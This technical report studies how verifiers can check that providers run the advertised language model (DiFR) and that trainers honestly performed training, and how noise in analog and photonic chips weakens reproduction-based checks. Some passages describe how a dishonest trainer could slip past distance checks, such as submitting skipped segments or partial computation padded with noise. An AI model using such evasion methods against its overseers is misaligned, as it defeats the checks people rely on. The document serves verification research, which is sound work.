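Averaging many comparisons may separate honest from dishonest results even when the two overlap too much for any single comparison to do so. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether a provider runs the language model it advertises or a cheaper version with compressed weights.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the program running it adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed used to generate the random numbers can add the same ones. At each step, it computes the totals, finds the token it would have picked, and subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for its own. The difference is zero if both picked the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens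 in honest runs. Each comparison starts from the provider's actual text, so disagreements do not accumulate, just as a training verifier restarts from a recorded checkpoint.

Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted runs. In a variant called Activation-DiFR, the provider also saves a short fingerprint of the model's internal values for some tokens, and the verifier compares this fingerprint with its own.

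Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by the probability that a batch of tokens from a dishonest run scores higher than one from an honest run. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the smallest batch they tested for which this probability exceeded 0.999. The model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check.

| Undisclosed change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
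|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 100 tokens | Does not check this |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 300 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Stored intermediate values compressed to 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | Not reached with 10,000 tokens | Does not check this |

How well a verifier can detect changes depends heavily on which runs count as honest. Token-DiFR could not reliably detect the change in temperature when the trusted runs came from two types of GPU, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider. Fingerprints also had to be larger when the GPUs differed. To detect the 8-bit compression with the same reliability, the provider had to save 0.28 bytes per token if both sides used H200 GPUs, but 7.25 bytes if it ran the model on an A100 and the verifier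 used an H200.

When an honest provider ran the same model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the average difference was 0.06. Compressing the weights to 4 bits in vLLM produced a smaller average difference of 0.05. Both averages exclude the few tokens that the verifier's settings rule out completely. A threshold on this average that accepted the honest Hugging Face run would also have accepted the compressed model. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest baseline, and they note that users have to decide which differences they consider harmless.

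### When honest error reaches 1

All of these experiments used digital chips. TAO's theoretical bounds don't apply to analog hardware, because they assume that the chip rounds every result as IEEE 754 prescribes, and no analog multiplier does this. An analog array's error depends on its devices, their temperature and noise that differs on each run, so a verifier can't calculate a bound from the number of additions. The verifier has to measure how much honest results vary and set its thresholds accordingly. Yao and colleagues expect that TAO could extend to other accelerators if each kind has its own calibration, but they also require that others can re-execute the computation.

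Measured thresholds would have to be wider on a noisier chip, which helps an attacker. In TAO's tests on Qwen3-8B, failed attacks aimed at the easiest answers to reach closed about 4% of the gap to the attacker's preferred answer at the normal thresholds and 11% at thresholds three times looser. Under the probabilistic bound, which is looser still, failed attacks closed 40% of the gap and some attacks succeeded. The thresholds needed for analog chips depend on the chips' actual errors, but it would be unsafe to assume that the 0% attack success rate at TAO's normal thresholds carries over.

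The distance check for whole training segments stops working at a definite point. The following derivation is a simple model, not a published result. Let S be the distance that the gradients alone would move the weights during a segment, and N the distance that fresh noise moves them. In a network with many weights, independent noise is almost perpendicular to the gradients' movement and to the noise of any other run, so the distances combine by Pythagoras's theorem. The model leaves out fixed deviations of the chip and any effect of the noise on later gradients.

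If the verifier recomputes the segment on a digital chip without noise, the honest reproduction error is

e = N / S

If it uses an analog chip that is just as noisy as the trainer's, both results contain noise and

e = √(2N² / (S² + N²))

Both expressions equal 1 when N = S, that is, when noise moves the weights as far as training does. A skipped segment also has an error of 1. When N exceeds S, an honestly computed segment therefore has a larger error than a skipped one, and any tolerance wide enough to accept the honest segment also accepts the skipped one. If the two chips are equally noisy, the honest error approaches √2 ≈ 1.41 as the noise grows.

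In practice, the limit is lower because the verifier needs a safety margin. SciCheck sets δ to ten times the largest honest error in calibration, so δ stays below 1 only if that error is below 0.1. In the simple model, noise may then move the weights by at most 10% of the distance S if the verifier's chip is digital, and by about 7% if both chips are analog. On ordinary GPUs, the convolutional network's calibration error reached 0.084, close to the limit of 0.1.

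The limit applies to checks that measure only distance. When N = S on two analog chips, half of each honest movement (measured by its squared length) comes from the same gradients, so the two movements have a correlation of about 0.5. A movement the trainer invented at random would have a correlation near 0 with an honest one. A verifier that also compared directions could therefore still recognise honest work at a noise level where distance alone no longer helps. A trainer could respond by computing only part of the segment, which gives roughly the right direction, and adding noise to make up the missing distance.

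## Why analog and photonic chips do not repeat their results

Much of the gap between an analog result and a digital one comes from errors that repeat, and a verifier who knows these errors can correct for them. Noise that changes from run to run causes another part of the gap and limits what a distance check can do.

Suppose an array should return 100 for a certain input. Three readings in a row give 103.2, 102.9 and 103.0, and three readings a day later give 98.1, 97.8 and 98.0. The excess of about 3 on the first day is a fixed deviation, an error that stays the same on one device. The fall of about 5 overnight is drift. The scatter of a few tenths within each day is fresh noise, which takes a new value at every operation. A verifier with access to the chip can measure the fixed deviation in advance. It can model the drift or measure the chip again near the time of the computation. It can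 also measure how widely fresh noise scatters the readings, but it can't predict any single reading.

### Phase-change memory

*Accurate Emulation of Memristive Crossbar Arrays for In-Memory Computing* (2020) calls phase-change memory arguably the most advanced resistive memory technology. Each cell contains a material that conducts well where its atoms form a crystal and poorly where they are disordered. Electric pulses set the cell's conductance by melting or recrystallising part of the material.

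Rasch and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, model a multiplication on such an array, based on measured devices. In simplified form, output i is

y_i = Σ_j (w_ij(t) + σ_w · ξ_ij) · x_j + Δ_i + σ_out · ξ_i

Here x_j is an input and w_ij(t) is the weight the cell holds at time t, including programming error and drift. Δ_i is the effect of voltage loss along the wires. Each ξ is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, redrawn for every multiplication, so the two terms with ξ are the fresh noise. A converter then rounds y_i to a digital value.

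**Programming error.** To store a weight, the chip sends a pulse, reads the conductance and repeats this until the value is close to the target. Rasch and colleagues give the standard deviation of the remaining error as

σ(g) = c_0 + c_1 · (g / g_max) + c_2 · (g / g_max)²

where g is the target conductance, g_max the largest one, and the constants are 0.263, 1.965 and -1.173 microsiemens. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, use a similar formula with an additional cubic term, whose constants come from a phase-change chip with 64 cores. The table evaluates both formulas, with g_max set to 25 microsiemens in the first.

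| Target, as a share of the maximum | Error in the first formula | Error in the formula for the 64-core chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% of the maximum | 1.4% of the maximum |
| 25% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 75% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 100% | 4.2% | 11.7% |

The programming error in a weight is fixed once the chip has written it, but writing the same weight again, even to the same cell, produces a different error. A verifier can know the typical size of the error in advance but has to measure the actual errors after each write. Measuring them is manageable for a chip that stores a finished model, but much harder for one that rewrites its weights throughout training.

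Better devices reduce the problem. Syed, Coccia and colleagues at IBM added a thin conducting layer beneath the phase-change material, so that the current depends less on the unstable disordered region (*Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, 2026). They could then program 18 different conductances to within 2% of their targets. They credit this partly to lower read noise, because the chip can't correct an error that it can't distinguish from noise in its readings.

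**Drift.** The disordered material slowly settles after each write, and its conductance falls according to a power law:

g(t) = g(t_0) · (t / t_0)^(-v)

The exponent v differs from cell to cell and depends on the stored conductance. Syed and colleagues measured a median v of 0.006 in one version of their design. A cell with that v loses 6.6% of its conductance between one second and one day after programming. At v = 0.05, an illustrative value for a less stable cell, it would lose 43%.

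The power law also means that drift slows with time since programming. Suppose the trainer performs a multiplication one minute after programming the array and repeats it an hour later. With v = 0.006, the formula gives a 2.4% fall in conductance between the two. If the array was programmed a day before the first multiplication, the fall is only 0.02%. An array that the trainer keeps reprogramming stays in the early period of faster drift, so a verifier would need to know when the trainer last wrote each cell.

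If all cells drifted by the same factor, multiplying the output by a single number would correct for it. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated this correction for three neural networks, one day after programming. Arrays within the same layer needed different correction factors because drift depends on the weights an array holds. The typical spread was 2% to 8%, and the largest was 22%.

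Temperature changes the conductance too. Under the Arrhenius equation, conductance is proportional to e^(-E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy that depends on the material. Syed and colleagues measured an E of 0.29 electronvolts for the disordered material and an average near 0.10 for their complete cells. Near room temperature, conductance therefore changes by about 3.7% per degree in the disordered material and 1.3% in the cells. Both figures apply to the low-conductance state, where the effect is strongest.

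**Read noise.** Even a cell that has settled gives a slightly different current at each reading. *Bayes2IMC* (2024), which uses measurements from more than 10,000 phase-change devices, reports that read noise is smaller than programming error. The size of the read noise depends on the stored conductance and on how long the circuit collects current for each reading, according to *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025).

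Averaging removes only part of this noise. Its strength at frequency f is proportional to 1/f, so each tenfold range of frequencies contributes equally to the variance. If a reading takes a nanosecond and the verifier calibrated the array a day ago, the fluctuations since then span about 14 tenfold ranges. Averaging readings over a full second removes about nine of these and leaves five. Assuming the 1/f pattern holds over the whole range, this reduces the noise to an estimated √(5/14), or 60%, of its original size. If the noise were independent from one nanosecond to the next, the same average would reduce it by a factor of more than 30,000. The verifier can therefore average out the fast part of read noise like fresh noise, but the slow part remains and behaves like drift.

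**Voltage loss along wires.** The wires in an array have some resistance, so cells far from the voltage source receive less than the full voltage. If a wire feeds n cells of conductance G and each piece of wire between them has resistance r, the last cell loses a share of roughly

r · G · n² / 2

of its voltage. This simple derivation ignores the fact that a lower voltage also draws less current. With n = 512, r = 0.1 ohm and G = 5 microsiemens (illustrative values), the loss is 6.6%, and it would be four times as large on a wire twice as long. In practice, positive and negative currents can partly cancel. In the simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, the resulting error was about 4% of the typical output for the worst matrix they checked. The loss depends on the inputs and on all the stored weights, but it is the same each time for the same inputs and weights, so a verifier can calculate it.

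**Converter rounding.** The converter rounds each output and clips any output beyond its range to the end of the range. Both operations follow exact rules, so a verifier can apply them too. But when an output lies near the boundary between two steps, a little fresh noise can change the digital result. Rasch and colleagues assume output noise of almost exactly half a converter step, in addition to the read noise of the cells.

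### How resistive memory differs

Resistive memory stores a weight in a thin oxide layer, whose conductance changes when a voltage moves oxygen atoms within it. Karfakis and Gupta simulated one type of resistive memory alongside phase-change memory, using published device measurements. They express the total error of the weights in effective bits:

b = log2( range / (√12 · σ) )

An ideal converter with b bits has 2^b steps, and its rounding errors have a standard deviation of one step divided by √12. A device has b effective bits if its errors are as large as that converter's. The phase-change results below are corrected for shared drift. The resistive arrays instead had a column of reference cells that aged along with the weights.

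| Time since programming | Phase-change memory | Resistive memory, programmed to within 0.2% | Resistive memory, programmed to within 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.62 bits | 5.17 bits | 4.50 bits |
| 1 hour | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.07 |
| 1 day | 4.27 | 4.14 | 3.91 |
| 5 days | 4.17 | 4.03 | 3.83 |

The more carefully programmed resistive array is more precise than the phase-change array at first, but becomes slightly less precise within an hour. After five days, programming ten times more accurately adds only 0.2 bits of precision. At about 4.2 bits, the typical error is around 3% of the largest weight.

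If a resistive-memory chip subtracts a fixed reference value instead of using reference cells, its memory cells add the same error to every output column as they settle. After five days, an image classifier that Karfakis and Gupta had not adapted to the hardware classified 24.8% of images correctly with reference cells and 0.1% with a fixed value. An error shared by a whole array is easier to measure than thousands of separate errors, but it can do more damage if the verifier's model omits it.

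### Photonic chips

Many photonic chips represent weights with interferometers. An interferometer splits a beam into two arms, delays the light in one of them and recombines the beams. The two waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the phase difference φ between the arms, and the fraction of light that leaves through one output is cos²(φ/2).

Small manufacturing differences in the width or length of an interferometer's arms add a phase error. Halfway between full and no transmission, an error of δ radians changes the output by about δ/2 of its maximum. The phase therefore has to be right to within 0.008 radians (0.45 degrees) to keep the output within one step of an 8-bit converter. This error is fixed, so the operator can measure it and cancel it by adjusting the phase. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an interferometer chip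 with light sensors that configured itself in this way.

The adjustment often uses small heaters, because heat changes the speed of light in silicon. Some of that heat also reaches neighbouring interferometers, an effect called thermal crosstalk. Given silicon's textbook thermo-optic coefficient, a temperature difference of one degree between arms 100 micrometres long shifts the phase of light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres by about 0.07 radians. A tenth of a degree is enough to change the output by nearly one 8-bit step. The crosstalk depends on all the heater settings, so loading new weights changes the errors in the weights already loaded.

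Light can also leak directly between channels. Xiang and colleagues list two interferometer chips with crosstalk below -20 decibels, so less than 1% of the power leaks. But a leaked wave with 1% of the signal's power has 10% of its amplitude, and if the two waves interfere, the detected power can change by about 20% in the worst case.

Active control can remove much of this slow variation. Another common design uses microrings, tiny ring-shaped light guides that each act on one wavelength. Xiang and colleagues report that the precision of microring weights rose from about 5 bits in 2017 to 7 bits in 2020 and 9 bits in 2022. The 9-bit experiment used continual small test changes to the rings to compensate for crosstalk and changes in the environment. These figures exclude noise from the laser and the detectors, which also affects a complete matrix product.

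A laser's power fluctuates slightly, which scales all the outputs of the array up or down together. With illustrative values, a laser with relative intensity noise of -150 decibels per hertz, read over a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz, would fluctuate by about 0.2%. A brighter laser doesn't help if its fluctuations grow in proportion, but an extra detector can measure them as they happen. The verifier could then correct for them if the trainer recorded the measurements.

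Each light detector also has thermal noise from the random motion of electrons in its circuit. This noise is equally large in bright and dim light, so doubling the light halves its relative size and gains one bit of precision. The power model in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) likewise doubles the required laser power for each additional output bit. Losses on the way to the detector raise the required power further. This effect is especially strong in large arrays, because they split each input beam among many outputs (*Photonic Neural Networks and Optics-informed Deep Learning Fundamentals*, 2023).

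### Shot noise

Light arrives as separate photons, so a perfect detector and a perfectly steady laser would still not give the same reading each time. To see how much the readings vary, divide a pulse of light into m intervals so short that the detector registers at most one photon in each. If the chance of registering one is p, the average count is N = mp. The variance is mp(1 - p), which is practically equal to N when p is tiny. The standard deviation is therefore √N, and

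signal-to-noise ratio = N / √N = √N

*Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) starts from the same distribution of photon counts, a Poisson distribution, and approximates it with a normal distribution when the count is large. *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* (2023) notes that special quantum states of light, such as squeezed light, can bring the noise below this limit. Better engineering can't bring the noise of ordinary laser light below it.

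Shot noise can be converted to effective bits with the formula that Karfakis and Gupta use for weights. If the brightest output has N photons, the range is N and the noise at that output is √N, so

b = log2( N / (√12 · √N) ) = ½ · log2(N) - 1.79

This gives about 3,000 photons for 4 bits, 49,000 for 6 bits and 786,000 for 8 bits. Each additional bit takes four times as much light, compared with twice as much when the noise is thermal.

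The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the total number of photons that reach a detector. In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021), each detector adds up the light from many multiplications, so this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With 512 inputs and an average of half a photon from each, a detector receives 256 photons. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 16, or about 2.2 effective bits by the formula above.

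### What a verifier can know about each error

The following table gives the verifier's options for each error. We derived them from how each error arises, because the hardware literature does not classify these errors by what a verifier could do about them.

| Source of variation | Kind | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Fixed until the next write | Measure it after each write |
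| Voltage loss along wires | Fixed for given weights and inputs | Calculate it |
| Converter offset and rounding | Fixed | Measure the offset and apply the rounding rule |
| Falling conductance | Drift | Model it and check with test inputs |
| Temperature | Drift | Model it from recorded temperatures |
| Read noise | Slow part like drift, fast part fresh | Recalibrate for the slow part, estimate the spread of the fast part |
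| Fabrication phase error | Fixed | Measure it |
| Thermal crosstalk | Fixed for given heater settings once temperatures settle | Model it or reduce it by feedback |
| Laser intensity noise | Fresh, but shared by all outputs | Use a recording from an extra detector |
| Detector thermal noise and shot noise | Fresh | Estimate the spread only |

Much of this knowledge applies to only one chip. A digital model of a physical neural network usually has to be calibrated to the individual device (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, *Beyond Silicon*, 2026). Rasch and colleagues expect that preparing a network separately for each chip would take too much time and money for widespread use, so they train networks to tolerate the variation across a whole chip family. A verifier who relied on a model of the whole family would have to treat each chip's fixed deviations as unknown noise, and would need a much wider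 tolerance.

### The hardware in late 2026

The analog chips that companies announced in 2026 are mainly for inference, often in small devices. In May, TetraMem announced that it had manufactured the MLX200, a resistive-memory chip for uses such as voice processing and wearables. Samples were expected in the second half of the year (Evertiq, *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone*, 2026). By October, TetraMem had finished designing a successor, the MLX300, for audio, vision and small language models. It holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights (Peddie, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, 2026). In November, Peddie's *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (2026) described the EN100, a small plug-in analog module with a target of 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts.

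Mythic, which makes analog inference chips, chose a type of flash memory for its next generation. The company release, GlobeNewswire's *Mythic® Selects memBrain™ Technology from Silicon Storage Technology®* (2026), claims that each cell can store up to 8 bits. A sum over hundreds of cells, read through a converter, can be less precise than the value stored in each cell.

Laboratory work is more informative about measured precision. Syed and colleagues computed complete matrix products on a 10 by 8 array of phase-change cells and achieved more than 5 effective bits. They report that analog memory systems usually achieve 3 to 4 bits. However, results from 80 cells are little guide to voltage loss in an array with hundreds of thousands.

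Photonic accelerators are harder to compare. Zhu and colleagues say the field is still moving from laboratory prototypes to deployable systems, and they warn that many published figures cover only the optical core, often leaving out the converters, memory, laser and control circuits. Their own comparison of three photonic designs sets 8-bit precision in the simulation, so it does not show that a real chip achieves that precision.

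Training updates a network's weights repeatedly, and these chips were not built for that. The flash cells in Mythic's announcement are rated for 100,000 write cycles. The 78,000-step ResNet-20 run in Jia and colleagues' experiments would use up most of those if it rewrote every cell at every step. Syed and colleagues tested their cells for a million cycles and consider this more than enough, because they expect users to reprogram the cells rarely. Photonic designs based on interferometer meshes also work best when the weights stay the same, since their phase shifters are typically slow to adjust. Researchers have nevertheless trained networks on analog hardware in the laboratory.

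### A running example

The calculations in later sections use a hypothetical array with 512 inputs and 512 outputs (262,144 weights). It has 8-bit converters, and each output has fresh noise with a standard deviation of one converter step. That is twice the output noise that Rasch and colleagues assume, which leaves some room for the read noise of the cells. In a photonic array, shot noise alone reaches one step at the brightest output if that output receives 65,536 photons, or 128 per input. The shot noise is then √65,536 = 256 photons, and one step is 1/256 of the range, which is also 256 photons.

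Together with rounding, this noise reduces the 8-bit converter to about 6.1 effective bits. If the same array performs the same multiplication twice, the two digital results agree at about 27% of the outputs, differ by one step at 43%, and differ by two or more at the remaining 30%. The chance that all 512 outputs agree is about 1 in 10^290, so a verifier who compared hashes of the results would reject practically every honest multiplication.

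A coarser converter would round away more of the noise. With 4 bits, each step would be 16 times as wide and 93% of the outputs would agree, but all 512 would agree only about once in 10^16 attempts.

The example assumes that the verifier has already corrected for fixed deviations and drift. Without that correction, the disagreement would be considerably larger. Suppose the weights are wrong by 3% of the largest weight, as in the simulated phase-change array after a day, and a typical weight is a quarter of the largest. If the errors are independent, a typical output of 30 steps would be off by about 12%, or 3.6 steps, compared with one step from fresh noise.

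## How much error one training update picks up

In the running example's 512 by 512 array, fresh noise and rounding together change a typical output by about 3.5%. One training update combines the results of many such multiplications. How much of their error reaches the weights depends mainly on where the trainer keeps the weights. Some designs keep an exact copy in digital memory and use the array only for multiplication. In others, the array holds the only copy, and training changes its cells directly.

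### Digital weights, analog multiplication

In the forward pass for one training example, the array multiplies each layer's input x by that layer's weights. Errors in the result carry over to the next layer, so the tenth layer's input already contains errors from nine multiplications.

In the backward pass, the array multiplies δ, the rate at which the loss changes with each output of a layer, by the same weights in the opposite direction. This step seems to need more precision than the forward pass. In *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026) simulated a network that reads house numbers in photographs. Using 8-bit converters in the forward pass lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Using them in the backward pass as well lowered it by about eight more points, and with 6-bit converters in both directions the network did little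 better than guessing.

The trainer then computes the gradient, which is δ_i · x_j for the weight that connects input j to output i. A digital processor adds almost no error here, but the errors in both factors carry over to the result. If x has a relative error a and δ an independent relative error b, the gradient for this example has a relative error of about √(a² + b²). When a and b are both 3.5%, this is 4.9%.

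Finally, the trainer updates the digital weights and copies them to the array. The digital update is exact apart from rounding, but the copy contains a new programming error. This error disturbs the multiplications only until the next copy, which again starts from the digital weights. It can still be the largest error. A weight error of 3% of the maximum, as in the simulated phase-change array, changes a typical output by about 12%. If the trainer rewrites the array after every update, the programming error, which is fixed during inference, behaves like fresh noise during training.

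The following is a rough estimate of how these errors combine, derived from illustrative inputs rather than measured. Suppose the weights are copied perfectly, each layer passes on relative errors unchanged, and each multiplication adds an independent relative error of 3.5%. In a 20-layer network, the gradient of any layer then depends on about 20 noisy products, some from the forward pass and some from the backward pass. The gradient's relative error is therefore 0.035 · √20, or about 16%.

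Averaging over a batch reduces the relative error only if the examples' gradients point in similar directions. If 128 gradients all point in the same direction, their sum is 128 times one gradient, while their independent errors grow only by a factor of √128, so the relative error falls from 16% to 1.4%. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, their sum also grows only by a factor of √128, and the relative error stays at 16%.

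The relative error r of a whole training step is the length of the fresh noise in the step divided by the length the step would have without noise. In this example, r is between 0.014 and 0.16.

Measurements on a photonic chip suggest errors of a similar size for single products. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 9.87 bits for products with a 256 by 256 matrix, which a 16 by 16 core computed piece by piece. This precision is measured against the full range of outputs that a row of weights could produce. Typical outputs are far smaller because positive and negative terms cancel. Assuming, for illustration, that the weights and inputs are spread evenly between -1 and 1, the reported error is about 5% of a typical output. Part of this error is a fixed offset rather than fresh noise.

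### Updating the weights inside the array

With digital weights, the trainer has to compute and store a full gradient matrix and write the result to the array. In-memory updates avoid this. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu et al., 2025) describes the usual method. The chip sends random trains of short electric pulses along the rows and columns, with the chance of a pulse proportional to the row's entry of x or the column's entry of δ. A cell changes only when pulses arrive on its row and column at the same moment. If a row fires in 20% of the time slots and a column in 10%, the cell where they cross changes in about 2% of the slots. The average change is therefore proportional to δ_i · x_j, as the gradient update requires.

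The drawback is that each update is coarse and random. Each pulse changes the weight by roughly a fixed amount Δ. Li and colleagues define the number of conductance states as the weight's range divided by Δ, and report that training usually needs at least 8 bits (256 states) to match digital accuracy. Resistive memory usually offers about 4 bits (16 states) per cell in practice, and magnetic memory offers only two states. Electrochemical cells can have thousands of states, but they use unstable materials and are hard to manufacture.

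How noisy is such an update? Suppose a step should change a weight by u, which is smaller than Δ, and the chip sends either one pulse or none. To get the right average, it must send the pulse with probability p = u/Δ. The variance of the change is then Δ · u - u², and if all weights need changes of the same size, the relative noise is

r = √(Δ/u - 1)

For a weight that ranges from -1 to 1 and a desired change of 0.0001 (illustrative values), r is 35 with 16 states, 8.8 with 256 and still 2.0 with 4,096. These calculated values follow the same pattern as a result by Li and colleagues, who prove that the variance is proportional to the learning rate times Δ. Lowering the learning rate normally makes training steadier, but here it makes the verifier's job harder because it shrinks the desired change faster than the noise. Halving the learning rate raises r by a factor of about 1.4.

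Positive and negative pulses also have unequal effects. Let q_+(w) be the strength of a positive pulse at weight w, relative to Δ, and q_-(w) the strength of a negative one. Li and colleagues split these into a symmetric part F and an asymmetric part G:

F(w) = (q_-(w) + q_+(w)) / 2

G(w) = (q_-(w) - q_+(w)) / 2

The update becomes

w_new = w + u · F(w) - |u| · G(w) + ζ

where u is now the desired change with its sign, and ζ is the random error from sending whole pulses. For example, let q_+ be 0.8 and q_- be 1.2, so that F is 1 and G is 0.2. A desired change of +0.01 becomes +0.008 on average, and a desired change of -0.01 becomes -0.012. After ten changes in each direction, the weight should be back where it started, but it has moved by about -0.04.

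This drift continues until the weight reaches its symmetric point, the value at which both kinds of pulse are equally strong. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* that weights keep drifting even from their best values. The gradient there is zero on average, but individual batches still push the weights up and down, and every push adds a little drift. Training behaves as if the loss included a penalty for moving away from the symmetric point, and noisier gradients strengthen the penalty.

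The symmetric point differs from device to device. A trainer can find it by sending alternating positive and negative pulses until the weight settles, then set the reference so that this point counts as zero. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues of a 512 by 512 array with fine steps (Δ = 0.001), this took more than 2,000 pulses to bring the average error below 1%. The number of pulses is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, so a device with finer steps needs more pulses to calibrate. Xiao and colleagues propose estimating the point during training instead.

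Longer training does not remove these errors. Under certain assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between the weights and their best values after T steps is at most

(a term that shrinks like 1/√T) + 4σ² · S + R · Δ

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient between batches, and S and R grow as the weights approach the ends of their range. The last two terms remain no matter how long training lasts. Li and colleagues also construct a case in which the error is this large, up to a constant factor.

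One proposed way to reduce this error is to build each weight from several arrays. The first holds a coarse value, and each further array learns a correction on a smaller scale. In theory, the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of arrays. In simulations, the method made image classifiers more accurate. A verifier would need each checkpoint to include the state of every array.

These theorems concern the distance from the best weights, whereas reproduction error is the distance between two runs. A bias that pulls both runs toward the same wrong weights does not separate them. But if the verifier's device has a different symmetric point from the trainer's, the two runs will drift apart in a consistent direction.

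### What researchers have trained so far

The physical demonstrations of complete training loops described here used very small networks. Ren and colleagues trained a network with 65 adjustable values on their photonic core to solve a noisy version of XOR, in which the correct class depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. The chip computed the products for the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient. A digital controller then added up the gradient over 200 examples, updated the weights and looked up the corresponding voltages in a calibration table, so this is a design with digital weights. After 80 updates, the network classified 94% of its training examples correctly. Ren and colleagues report a single run and did not test the network on new examples.

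*Fully analog end-to-end online training with real-time adaptibility on integrated photonic platform* (Guo, Aadhi and colleagues, 2025) trained only two weights on a chip. Its system changes the weights slightly at random, measures how the loss responds and adjusts the weights accordingly, so it needs no backward pass. Accuracy was above 90% when a straight line separated the two classes and above 80% when one class filled a band with the other class on both sides. The paper also describes a larger network with 210 weights, but only in simulation. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal, 2026) also only simulated its network, which has 1,796 weights, and tuned it on a digital model of the chip with typical hardware errors added.

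*Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) describes in-memory learning on physical filamentary memristors, resistive memory that conducts through a thin filament. According to Dupuis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, the experiment trained only the final classifier layers. An ordinary pretrained network supplied the image features.

The largest demonstration of training with optical hardware is probably by Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on film dialogue. Their method, direct feedback alignment, sends the error at the network's output to each layer through a fixed random matrix, instead of passing it back layer by layer as ordinary backpropagation does. The optical device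 can therefore multiply by the fixed matrix while the trained weights stay digital. The method does not suit every network. In a digital comparison by Dupuis and colleagues, a small image classifier reached 38.7% accuracy with direct feedback alignment and 86.3% with backpropagation.

The best evidence here on larger-scale in-memory training comes from Dupuis and colleagues, who combined device measurements with simulation. They recorded how 1,189 phase-change cells and 1,268 filamentary memristors responded to thousands of identical pulses. They then trained a simulated network with 6.79 million weights, each made of two devices that followed recorded responses. At each step, a device received either one pulse or none, with no check of the resulting conductance. They compared backpropagation with their own local rule, which trains each layer from its own outputs. The following results are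 for the house-number task.

| Device data | Learning rule | Accuracy | Pulses per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change | Backpropagation | 82.2% | 378 |
| Phase-change | Local rule | 82.5% | 6.4 |
| Filamentary | Backpropagation | 31.5% | 3,279 |
| Filamentary | Local rule | 84.9% | 1,688 |

With exact digital updates, backpropagation reached 95.1% and the local rule 93.6%. Dupuis and colleagues attribute backpropagation's poor results on filamentary devices to compounding errors. A wrong weight in a late layer distorts the signal sent back to all earlier layers, which then receive wrong updates too. The simulation leaves out effects that arise only in a complete array, such as voltage loss along the wires. It also used each recorded response about 11,000 times, because the network has about 13.6 million devices.

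The noise in the recordings had many more large jumps than a bell curve predicts. An average pulse lowered the conductance of a filamentary device by 3.2 nanosiemens. At the same pulse voltage, 2.6% of the devices had at least one pulse that lowered it by more than 25 microsiemens, nearly 8,000 times the average. A few such jumps can account for most of the distance between two runs.

### From one step to a segment

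A verifier usually re-executes many steps before it compares the weights. The following derivation, which is not a published result, shows how the reproduction error e depends on the number of steps k. Suppose each step would move the weights a distance s without noise, and adds independent noise of length r · s. The noise from different steps points in unrelated directions, so its total length after k steps is about √k · r · s.

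The distance that training itself covers depends on the directions of the steps. If they all point the same way, it is k · s. If they wander in unrelated directions, it is only √k · s. Against a replay without noise, the error is therefore

e = r / √k if the steps point the same way

e = r if they wander

Real training lies in between. If c is the average correlation between the directions of two different steps, then e = r / √(1 + (k - 1) · c). With 50 steps and a correlation of 0.1, the error is 0.41 · r. In SciCheck's experiments, the partly fabricated segment had an error close to the random-walk value, which is some evidence for wandering, although it comes from only one segment of one small network.

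If the verifier replays the segment on equally noisy hardware, the error is √2 times as large when the noise is small compared with the movement. For larger noise, the error itself levels off near √2, as in the earlier formula for two noisy chips.

A constant bias instead adds the same error, of length b · s, at each step, so the total after k steps is k · b · s. The reproduction error is b if the steps all point the same way and b · √k if their directions are random. The table assumes r = 0.1, b = 0.02 and a replay with neither the noise nor the bias.

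| Steps in the segment | Noise, same direction | Noise, wandering | Bias, same direction | Bias, wandering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.200 |

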